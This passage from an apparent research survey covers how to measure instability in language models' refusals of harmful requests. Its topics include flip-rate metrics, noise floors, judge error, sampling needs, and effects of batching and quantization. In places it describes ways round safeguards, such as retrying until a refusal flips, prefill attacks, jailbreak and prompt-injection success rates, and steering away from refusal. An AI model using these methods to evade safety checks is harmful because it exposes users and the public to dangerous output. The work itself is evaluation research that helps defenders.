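In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) measure a classifier's *sensitivity* to rephrased instructions. They average the model's label probabilities over the rephrasings, compute the entropy of that average, and divide it by the entropy of an even split, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If the twenty responses in the example had come from twenty wordings, the sensitivity would be 1.44/1.58 = 0.91. The measure is easy to apply to new requests because it doesn't require the correct label.

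Their second measure, *consistency*, compares two inputs that belong to the same class. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label shares. Suppose another request that should get a refusal received 16 refusals and 4 partial answers. Its distance from the example is ½(0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30, so the consistency is 0.70. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, the rephrasings are causing similar mistakes on many inputs, and Errica and colleagues recommend fixing the prompt. Low consistency might mean the problem is in the model.

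In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) score each response between 0 and 1 and average the absolute difference in score over all pairs of wordings of the same request. The PromptSensiScore is the mean of these averages over all requests, and they consider a model robust if its PromptSensiScore is below 0.1. The response scores were meant for correctness or answer quality, so anyone applying the method to refusals must decide how to score partial help. With refusal at 0, partial help at 0.5 and compliance at 1, the example scores 0.40. It scores 0.27 if partial help counts as refusal and 0.53 if it counts as compliance.

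It's also possible to compare totals for a whole set of requests. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, vary only the format of a prompt, such as its spacing, separators and capital letters. If m(f) is the model's score with format f, the spread is

spread = max_f m(f) − min_f m(f).

Testing every format on every question would take too many model runs, so FormatSpread, a tool from Sclar and colleagues, uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. At each step, it draws a plausible score for every format based on the results so far. It then tests the format with the highest draw, or the lowest when searching for the worst, on another small batch of questions. The researchers used accuracy as the score, but a safety tester could use the refusal rate.

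Spread can be zero even when a model is very unstable. Suppose a model receives the same 100 requests in two formats. In the first format, it refuses requests 1 to 50 and answers the rest, and in the second it does the reverse. Its refusal rate is 50 percent both times, so the spread is zero, even though its decision changes on every request. Zhuo and colleagues make the same objection to measures based on totals.

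Spread can also appear when format has no effect. If a model has a 90 percent chance of refusing each of 100 requests in every format, random variation alone will separate the best and worst of ten formats by about 9 percentage points on average. A large spread is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

Zhou and colleagues instead count the *union* of failures, the share of requests that received an unsafe answer in at least one wording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9 percent of answers to the original wording were unsafe and no other wording had a higher rate, but the union across all five wordings was 27.8 percent. The 12.9-point gap comes from requests that failed in some wordings but not others. The union measures exposure to failure rather than instability, since a model that always complies has a union of 100 percent and never flips. The union also cannot fall as testers add wordings.

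### Measures of meaning and style

The measures above depend on a judge's labels. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, instead group sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over the resulting groups. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.36 bits, while merging the first two gives 0.47 bits.

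Semantic entropy was designed for factual questions, and responses with different meanings can reflect the same safety decision. For example, two refusals may offer different advice, and two harmful answers may describe different methods. If the three labels in the example corresponded exactly to three meanings, the semantic entropy would be 1.44 bits. If all twenty responses differed in meaning, it would be 4.32 bits, even with the same safety labels.

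Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measured the distance between responses in an embedding space, where texts with similar content and style lie close together. They tested older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. This measure detects changes of tone that safety labels don't capture, but it is a poor substitute for those labels. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their original prompts at temperature 0, 98 percent of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, but the safety label never changed.

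### Instability and the compliance rate

If there are only two labels, a request's compliance rate p determines its instability. The variance of the label is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The probability that two responses disagree is twice the variance, 2p(1 − p), and the stability index is the larger of p and 1 − p. The entropy also depends only on p.

All these measures are symmetric. A model that complies with a request 98 percent of the time is exactly as stable as one that refuses it 98 percent of the time, and a model that answers every harmful request has perfect stability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use such a measure for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency is

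(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

Success rates of 2 and 98 percent both give a score of 0.92. For a single task, this measure depends only on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

This complicates claims that instability predicts which requests will fail. Among requests that a model answers less than half the time, ranking by instability gives exactly the same order as ranking by compliance rate, so Larsen's correlations between the two partly follow from how instability is calculated. If attacks succeed more often on unstable requests in an experiment, the reason may only be that attacks work better on requests the model already answers sometimes. That would still be useful to know, but testers could learn it from the compliance rate.

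Adding a third label for partial help weakens the connection, because a model can switch between refusing and partially helping without ever fully complying. The connection remains strong where partial answers are rare.

For a whole model, the average compliance rate leaves instability more open. If request i has compliance rate pᵢ and the average over requests is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ between requests.

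Suppose two models each comply with 10 percent of harmful requests overall. One always answers the same tenth of the requests and always refuses the rest, so its instability is zero. The other answers each request 10 percent of the time, so its average variance is 0.09, the highest possible for that compliance rate. Testing each request once would give both models about the same score, but repeated tests would show that a persistent user can eventually get the second model to answer any of the requests.

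Instability can therefore add information about models even where it adds none about single requests. To show that it does, a study must compare models or requests with similar compliance rates, or check whether instability improves a prediction that already uses the compliance rate.

### Noise floors

When a researcher rewords a request and the label changes, the label might have changed anyway on a second run with the original wording. Researchers measure this noise floor by repeating the experiment with nothing of interest changed and counting how often the label flips.

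Zhou and colleagues checked for random variation by sending each of their 370 original prompts five times at temperature 0 to two of their five models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No prompt that got a safe response the first time got an unsafe one on a repeat. For these two models, the new failures that appeared with other wordings are therefore very unlikely to be random. The result doesn't extend to higher temperatures, where sampling also causes responses to flip between safe and unsafe.

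*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) applies the same logic to training. It measures how much a small model's tendency to abstain from answering has declined relative to a reference model. It then subtracts the apparent decline between random seeds of the reference model itself and counts only the remainder as an effect of training.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used a placebo. They studied guard models, which decide whether to block an action before an AI agent carries it out. Each guard judged 1,220 actions, and the only thing that changed was the wording of the user's request to the agent. The placebo version merely added a space at the end of the request and reduced double spaces to single ones. They define

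placebo-adjusted flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate after the placebo,

where the flip rate is the share of individual verdicts that differ from the verdict on the original wording.

Subtracting the placebo rate can reverse a comparison between guards. Under six English rewordings, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, gpt-oss-120b changed between 12.4 and 14.9 percent of its verdicts, the most of any guard. But it also changed 12.7 percent after the placebo. ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this job, changed 2.4 to 7.1 percent after rewording and 1.6 percent after the placebo. Averaged over the six rewordings, the excess over the placebo rate was about 0.5 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 3.5 for ShieldAgent.

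No general-purpose model in the experiment exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points on average. The four purpose-built guards exceeded theirs by 1.3 to 3.5 points. For at least the noisiest guards, most of the flips that a naive test would have attributed to wording were noise. The experiment tested verdicts on an agent's actions, and a chatbot's own refusals may respond differently to rewording.

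A placebo differs from a rerun because its extra spaces change the tokens that the model reads, so a deterministic model can flip after a placebo but not on an identical repeat. A rerun is the right comparison for testing whether any change to the text matters, while a placebo is better for isolating the effect of different words.

Subtracting the noise rate also underestimates the effect of wording when the noise is large, because a random flip sometimes cancels a real one. If noise flips a two-way verdict with probability a, and the new wording independently changes it with probability b, the observed flip rate is a + b − 2ab. Subtracting a leaves b(1 − 2a). At the noise level of gpt-oss-120b, the adjusted rate would be about three quarters of the true effect.

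*JudgeSense* (2026) found a similar problem in language models used as judges. On all four tasks, judges agreed with themselves less when their instructions were reworded than when identical instructions were rerun. But judges that often disagreed with themselves on identical runs appeared less sensitive to wording, because their agreement was already low. Noise can therefore inflate a raw flip rate and also hide the effect of rewording.

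Researchers can separate the sources of variation directly if they run each wording enough times. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits a score's variance into differences between questions, between wordings of the same question, and between runs of the same wording. If each wording is run only once, the last two can't be separated, and the variance attributed to wording is only an upper limit on wording's actual contribution.

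### Judge error

The judge adds noise as well. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, with a fixed model version and temperature 0. Verdicts changed between identical runs at rates ranging from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 percent for the least stable judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5 percent overall, but around 40 percent on the items where its verdict changed at least once. These judges rated quality rather than safety, but close calls are likely to be a problem in both cases.

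Even a judge with a low error rate can produce many false flips. Suppose a judge mislabels 1 percent of responses at random. A request that the model always refuses then has a 5 percent chance of showing at least one flip after five runs and an 18 percent chance after twenty. Real errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same borderline responses, so fewer requests show false flips than this calculation suggests, but those flips are concentrated on the requests that matter most to instability research.

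Larsen measured part of this error by checking whether the judge gave identical responses the same label. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced exactly the same text in all five runs for 154 requests, and the judge's labels disagreed for nine of them, or 5.8 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, they disagreed for one of 643. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably increased the disagreement. At least nine of the 81 flips that Larsen recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 were therefore judge error, and the true number may be higher because this check covers only identical texts.

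The number of labels also affects the measured flip rate. Across Larsen's four models, an average of 24.9 percent of requests had a flip when responses were labeled as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The average fell to 17.8 percent when partial help was counted as compliance, and to 11.4 percent when it was counted as refusal. More than half of the three-label flips were therefore only between partial help and refusal.

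Researchers usually check a judge by comparing it with another judge or a person. Raw agreement can be misleading when most responses are refusals. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1 percent of labels, but two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance:

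κ = (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.86 for unsafe answers. It was 0.67 on a different sample of 250 with a second model as judge.

A consistent judge may still be wrong. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's decisions on clean and slightly corrupted versions of the same text, and explicitly treats the flip rate as a measure of stability rather than correctness. A judge that labels every response a refusal would never flip. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing its flip rate with a confidence interval. This would reveal random error, but detecting a consistent bias requires human labels.

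### How many samples a rare failure needs

If a model complies with a request with probability p on each run, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a request fails 2 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. The other 90 percent of the time, the request will appear stable. A tester needs 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

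When none of n runs fails, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After a hundred runs without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent. The shortcut gives too high a limit for very small samples, but the exact limit is still 45 percent after five runs without a failure.

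To measure their noise floor, Zhou and colleagues repeated 370 requests five times each and found no new failures. This gives an upper limit of about 3/370, or 0.8 percent, though they report 1.0 percent because they used a slightly more cautious interval. The limit applies to the share of similar requests that would show a new failure in five repeats. An individual request could still fail more than 1 percent of the time, since five repeats are too few to rule that out.

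Testing many requests a few times each can measure a model's overall instability well but miss most of the individual requests that could fail. If each of 876 requests had a 2 percent failure rate, running each one five times would produce about 88 failures, enough for a decent estimate of the average rate, but about 790 of the requests would show no failure. Predicting which requests will fail therefore takes far more sampling than comparing models, unless the tester can measure the margin directly.

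Detecting a change after deployment also takes many responses. An operator needs roughly 1,100 independent responses before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 2 percent failure rate from a 4 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. Repeats at temperature 0 may provide much less information than the same number of independent responses, because a thousand identical runs of a fully deterministic system count as a single trial.

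## Repeated sampling of the same request

The simplest test of instability is to send a model the same request again. Larsen ran 876 direct harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds per temperature. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B produced 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, judged the responses.

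### Flip rates by temperature and model

When only the seed varied, an average of 7.8 percent of requests had a flip at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Rates for individual models ranged from about 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0 and from 12.6 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the flips at temperature 0 most likely come from rounding in batched computation or from the judge. Llama-3.1-8B wrote identical text under all five seeds for 73.4 percent of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6 percent.

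Higher temperatures cause more flips because more answers stray from the model's usual refusal. On prompts that open models had refused under greedy decoding, Howard and colleagues found that 43 percent of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy response within the first four tokens. About half of these were still refusals, but worded differently, and the rest did not match any known refusal opening.

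Pooling all twenty runs gives higher flip rates, since there are more chances for a different label:

| Model | Mean stability index | Requests with a flip | Requests with index below 0.8 | Responses that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

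A deployed chatbot normally runs at one temperature, so the fixed-temperature figures are closer to what its users would encounter.

Requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics and book passages, probably account for most of the instability. Larsen classed 89.3 percent of the 112 copyright requests as unstable, while at most 12.0 percent of all requests were unstable for any one model. This weakens the overall flip rate as a warning about serious harm, because a model that responds inconsistently to requests for song lyrics may still consistently refuse requests about weapons. Separate flip rates for each category of request would be more informative.

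### How much of the instability is real

As the previous section described, counting partial help as compliance lowers the average flip rate from 24.9 percent to 17.8 percent, and counting it as refusal lowers the rate to 11.4 percent.

Larsen also had a second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, label the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5. Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate for these two models from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Larsen cautions that the difference doesn't measure judge error, because the judges may share some errors and the discarded responses include truly borderline ones. Discarding responses also leaves fewer per request, which by itself makes a flip less likely.

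The judges disagreed about full compliance as well as partial help. Of the responses Claude labeled as full compliance, Llama-3.1-70B labeled 940, nearly a third, as refusals. Claude labeled six responses as refusals that Llama labeled as full compliance.

The check on identical texts matters most for Qwen 2.5, but it covered only 154 of that model's requests. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest, it would have produced about 51 of the model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives only one or two flips. Some of the apparent difference in stability between these two models could be due to the judge. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

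With either binary labels or the two-judge check, between about half and three quarters of the flips remain. The two reductions shouldn't be added together, because both methods remove many of the same disputes over whether a response is a refusal or partial help. These models do change their decisions between runs, but less often than the headline figure.

### How reliable is a single test?

Using Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama-3.1-70B judge, Larsen measured how often one response had the same label as the majority of all twenty. It did so 92.5 percent of the time. The majority of three responses matched 95.1 percent of the time, and the majority of ten matched 97.8 percent. At a fixed temperature, the comparison was with the majority of five:

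| Temperature | One response | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These percentages somewhat overstate how reliable a single test is, because the response being checked is also one of the five or twenty that determine the majority. They are also high because most requests never flip. All of the errors occur on requests that do, where a single response gives the wrong label about a quarter of the time.

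Larsen recommends at least three responses per request. This makes the majority label more reliable, but that label can hide a failure. Suppose a model complies with a request 20 percent of the time. A single test records a refusal 80 percent of the time, and a majority vote over three tests does so 90 percent of the time. More votes make the refusal label even more likely, although the model still gives a harmful answer to one user in five. Testers who want to find failures should report the compliance rate or count any harmful answer as a failure.

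Sampling one response per request is much less of a problem for estimating a model's average than for judging individual requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs under greedy decoding reproduced only 12 to 58 percent of responses exactly, and 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the verdicts flipped. The flips went in both directions and nearly canceled, so each model's summary score moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight runs. Single tests can therefore rank models fairly well while giving the wrong verdict on many individual requests.

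### Stability, compliance and refusal

Compliance and stability are negatively correlated within each model (−0.47 to −0.70), which Larsen interprets as a sign that the models give less consistent responses to borderline requests. However, much of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined.

A hypothetical model receives 100 requests, never answers 80 of them, answers 10 half the time and always answers the other 10. The rank correlation between its compliance rate and its stability index is −0.58, in the middle of Larsen's range. If it instead answers 15 requests half the time and 5 always, the correlation is −0.78. With 5 answered half the time and 15 always, it is −0.37. The correlation mainly reflects what share of the answered requests are always answered. It provides no separate evidence that unstable requests are more dangerous or easier to jailbreak.

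Models that refused more often also tended to flip more often, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 8B at opposite ends of the table. An earlier version of Larsen's paper suggested that there might be a tradeoff between stability and caution. The rank correlation between refusal rate and flip rate is 0.8, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance one time in six. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would arise by chance one time in 24.

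The comparison shows that refusal rate and stability don't always rise together. A developer could make a model more cautious by having it refuse requests it had always answered, but the model would become less stable if it refused them only some of the time. Larsen didn't test any jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show which of the four models would resist them best.

### What a user gains by retrying

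Instability matters even if it doesn't predict jailbreaks, because anyone who gets a refusal can ask again and get another randomly sampled response without knowing how to attack a model.

Larsen estimated how many tries a user would need to get full compliance, using the 454 combinations of model and request that produced it at least once in twenty runs. The median expected number was two, and for 69 percent of these combinations a user would expect success within five. These figures make retrying look easier than it usually is, because they exclude the 87 percent of the 3,504 combinations tested that never produced full compliance. The 454 also include requests that the model answered most or all of the time.

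Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, a hundred times each. They used temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods recorded a success. With a hundred, a keyword rule counted at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80 percent of requests and a model judge for 50 percent. An informal manual check found at least one success for about 42 percent. Some of the responses that the keyword rule counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

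The best of the eight jailbreaks that Nguyen and colleagues tried on this model succeeded on 30 percent of requests, according to the same model judge. Plain repetition succeeded on more, but with a hundred tries per request, far more than the jailbreaks were given. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can raise the success rate of any jailbreak if one success per request is enough. Attack success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

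In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and compared the results with one greedy answer per request.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
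| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark as failures 63 percent of requests that the model always answered safely. The judge's error rate is probably lower than that, at least on answers like Olmo's, because it flagged only 17.9 percent of the same requests when Olmo answered them. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 responses that a judge had rated harmful. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered some attack success rates substantially, but repeated sampling was still much more effective than sampling a single answer.

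Most of the requests that failed in Angell and colleagues' experiment would look stable in a test with five or twenty runs. The number of runs can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. An instability score based on a handful of runs could therefore give the wrong safety ranking when someone automates thousands of retries, though it may be adequate when someone tries ten times by hand.

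Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure these rare failures. They steer a copy of the model away from refusal, sample k answers from it, and correct for the steering:

estimated harm probability = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge considers answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that answer from the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability from the steered copy. A harmful answer that is a hundred times more likely under steering counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, but it could rank requests that never flip in an ordinary test.

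An operator can make retries less useful by lowering the temperature, since the model then gives nearly the same answer each time. But if the model answers a harmful request 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, it may answer it every time at a lower temperature, so greater stability does not guarantee fewer harmful answers.

### Larger and newer models

There is much less evidence about repeated plain requests to the largest commercial models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which asked models to score a pseudoscientific statement about human genetics, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and in 3 of 20 when tested again later. That difference could easily be chance. The model also refused on only some runs at temperature 0. These results show that flips are not limited to small models, but they come from a single request that did not ask for dangerous help, so they can't show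 how common flips are.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In one test, Mythos 5.1 acted as a coding agent and received each of 61 malicious requests ten times. It refused in 90.3 percent of the runs, which leaves about 59 runs without a refusal. The published average doesn't show whether these came from six requests the model almost never refused or from one run each of nearly all 61.

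Anthropic and OpenAI both report results over many attack attempts. In the multi-turn jailbreak test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model given n attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios.

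These attempts used different attack texts, so they don't measure the effect of resending one request. But they show why a success rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate the risk over many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 0.3 percent chance of success, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success. The actual number was much lower because the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, with the number of attempts fixed in advance.

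## Batching, numerical precision and quantization

Larsen's models sometimes wrote different texts even at temperature 0, and those differences must have come from the computer's arithmetic.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

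Number formats used in practice have the same problem on a smaller scale. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, it is 1.0043 in either order.

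Each logit is the result of many sums, which the graphics processor (GPU) computes on many cores in parallel. When the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

Thinking Machines attributes the variation in a language model's answers to the same prompt, in ordinary use, to changes in batch size. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no individual user can see or control. Many researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, have instead blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel computations run. Thinking Machines argues against this explanation for ordinary use because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave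 exactly the same bits every time, and a typical server that receives the same batch twice returns the same answers.

The resulting shifts in the logits matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Under a different setup, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked a different word and the texts diverged from there. The gap between the two logits had moved by about 0.12, while every change in the test on Qwen2.5-0.5B was within 0.05.

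In the Thinking Machines experiment, all 1,000 answers to a question about the physicist Richard Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later splits brought the number of different texts to 80. A model that was going to refuse would normally have done so before a split that late.

Long answers contain more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

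| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0% |

With only 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points, which exaggerates the instability. But on a larger set of mathematics problems, the text of more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether refusals are similarly sensitive. They could be in a reasoning model, which often writes thousands of tokens before deciding whether to refuse.

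### Removing the noise

Computing in FP32 removes nearly all of this variation but takes twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each to 32 bits just before use. This uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

The other remedy is to fix the order of addition. A *kernel* is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, and a *batch-invariant kernel* adds numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With such kernels, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical, but Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds to write a thousand short answers, compared with 26 seconds with the standard kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for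 running models. A server with these kernels would show no instability in a batching test, although the model would be just as easy to jailbreak.

### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32, using greedy decoding. The experiment scored 31,410 responses, some to harmful or otherwise sensitive requests and some to ordinary test questions. Safety labels changed 0.51 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent for labels on ordinary questions, which suggested that refusals were especially sensitive to batching.

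In the manual check described earlier, only 17 of 63 apparent flips were real, which lowers the estimated flip rate for safety labels to about 0.16 percent. This figure is rough because one person did all the checking, but it's no longer clearly above the rate for ordinary questions. In Kadadekar's later test of 15 models, safety labels and those for ordinary questions flipped about equally often.

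Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, comparing five mixtures of requests with 14,250 responses in total, and found no overall effect. But the experiment could only have detected a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected flip rate. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went from safe to unsafe, which would be worrying if it held up. However, Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1 percent of cases, and in the 15-model test more flips went toward refusal (159) than toward compliance (81).

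The clearest result comes from Kadadekar's rerun, on one GPU, of 55 cases in which a label had changed in the first experiment. With standard kernels, 22 labels flipped, all on safety prompts, and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no label or text changed. Because Kadadekar chose the 55 cases for having flipped before, 22 out of 55 doesn't measure how common such flips are. But the comparison shows that the order of addition caused them, at least for these three small models on this server software and GPU.

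### How quantization works

Quantization rounds much more coarsely. Suppose a small group of a model's weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the software spaces them 0.1 apart and stores a weight of 0.234 as 0.2. Eight bits can represent 256 values, about 0.006 apart. The largest rounding error is 0.05 with four bits and 0.003 with eight.

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Two popular alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, first run sample text through the model, then choose stored values that change its computations less. GGUF is a file format people often use to run models on their own computers, with quantized versions from about 2 to 8 bits per weight. Some servers also quantize the *key-value cache*, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

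Unlike batching noise, the rounding errors in quantized weights stay the same from run to run. Quantization in effect produces a slightly different model, in which each request's margin has shifted by a fixed amount. A tester can therefore detect the resulting flips only by comparing the quantized model with the original.

The effects of batching and quantization can also combine. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. One common 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), rounds the activations as well as the weights, which made the models' answers depend on the other items in the batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57 to 119 percent as many answers as quantization did. The 4-bit format NF4 keeps activations at 16 bits, and models using it gave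 answers that did not depend on the batch. A tester who compares an LLM.int8() model with its original could easily mistake an effect of batching for an effect of quantization.

### Many flips, little net change

Quantization can flip many of a model's responses between refusal and compliance without making the model less safe overall, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured both the flips and the net change in three small models. The models received 562 harmful requests under a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Decoding was greedy, and rerunning the unquantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 requests reproduced every response exactly, so rerunning alone caused no flips in this check.

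| Model | Labels flipped, 8-bit | Net change in harmful answers, 8-bit | Labels flipped, 4-bit | Net change in harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same flip rate, but only Qwen2.5-3B became easier to attack, so an operator couldn't have used the flip rate to tell which model had become less safe. The size of the change is uncertain because many replies reached the length limit before it was clear whether the model would help. Kaya labeled a sample of the replies and estimated the increase in attack success for Qwen2.5-3B at 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 33.

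Kaya also sampled three answers to each request, before and after 4-bit quantization, to see whether the labels became less stable. The average variance of the label rose from 0.075 to 0.103 for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 0.091 to 0.101, which could be due to chance. So instability clearly increased only in the model whose resistance to the attack had fallen, as the early-warning hypothesis predicts. But this compares only two models, and the higher compliance rate itself causes part of the increase.

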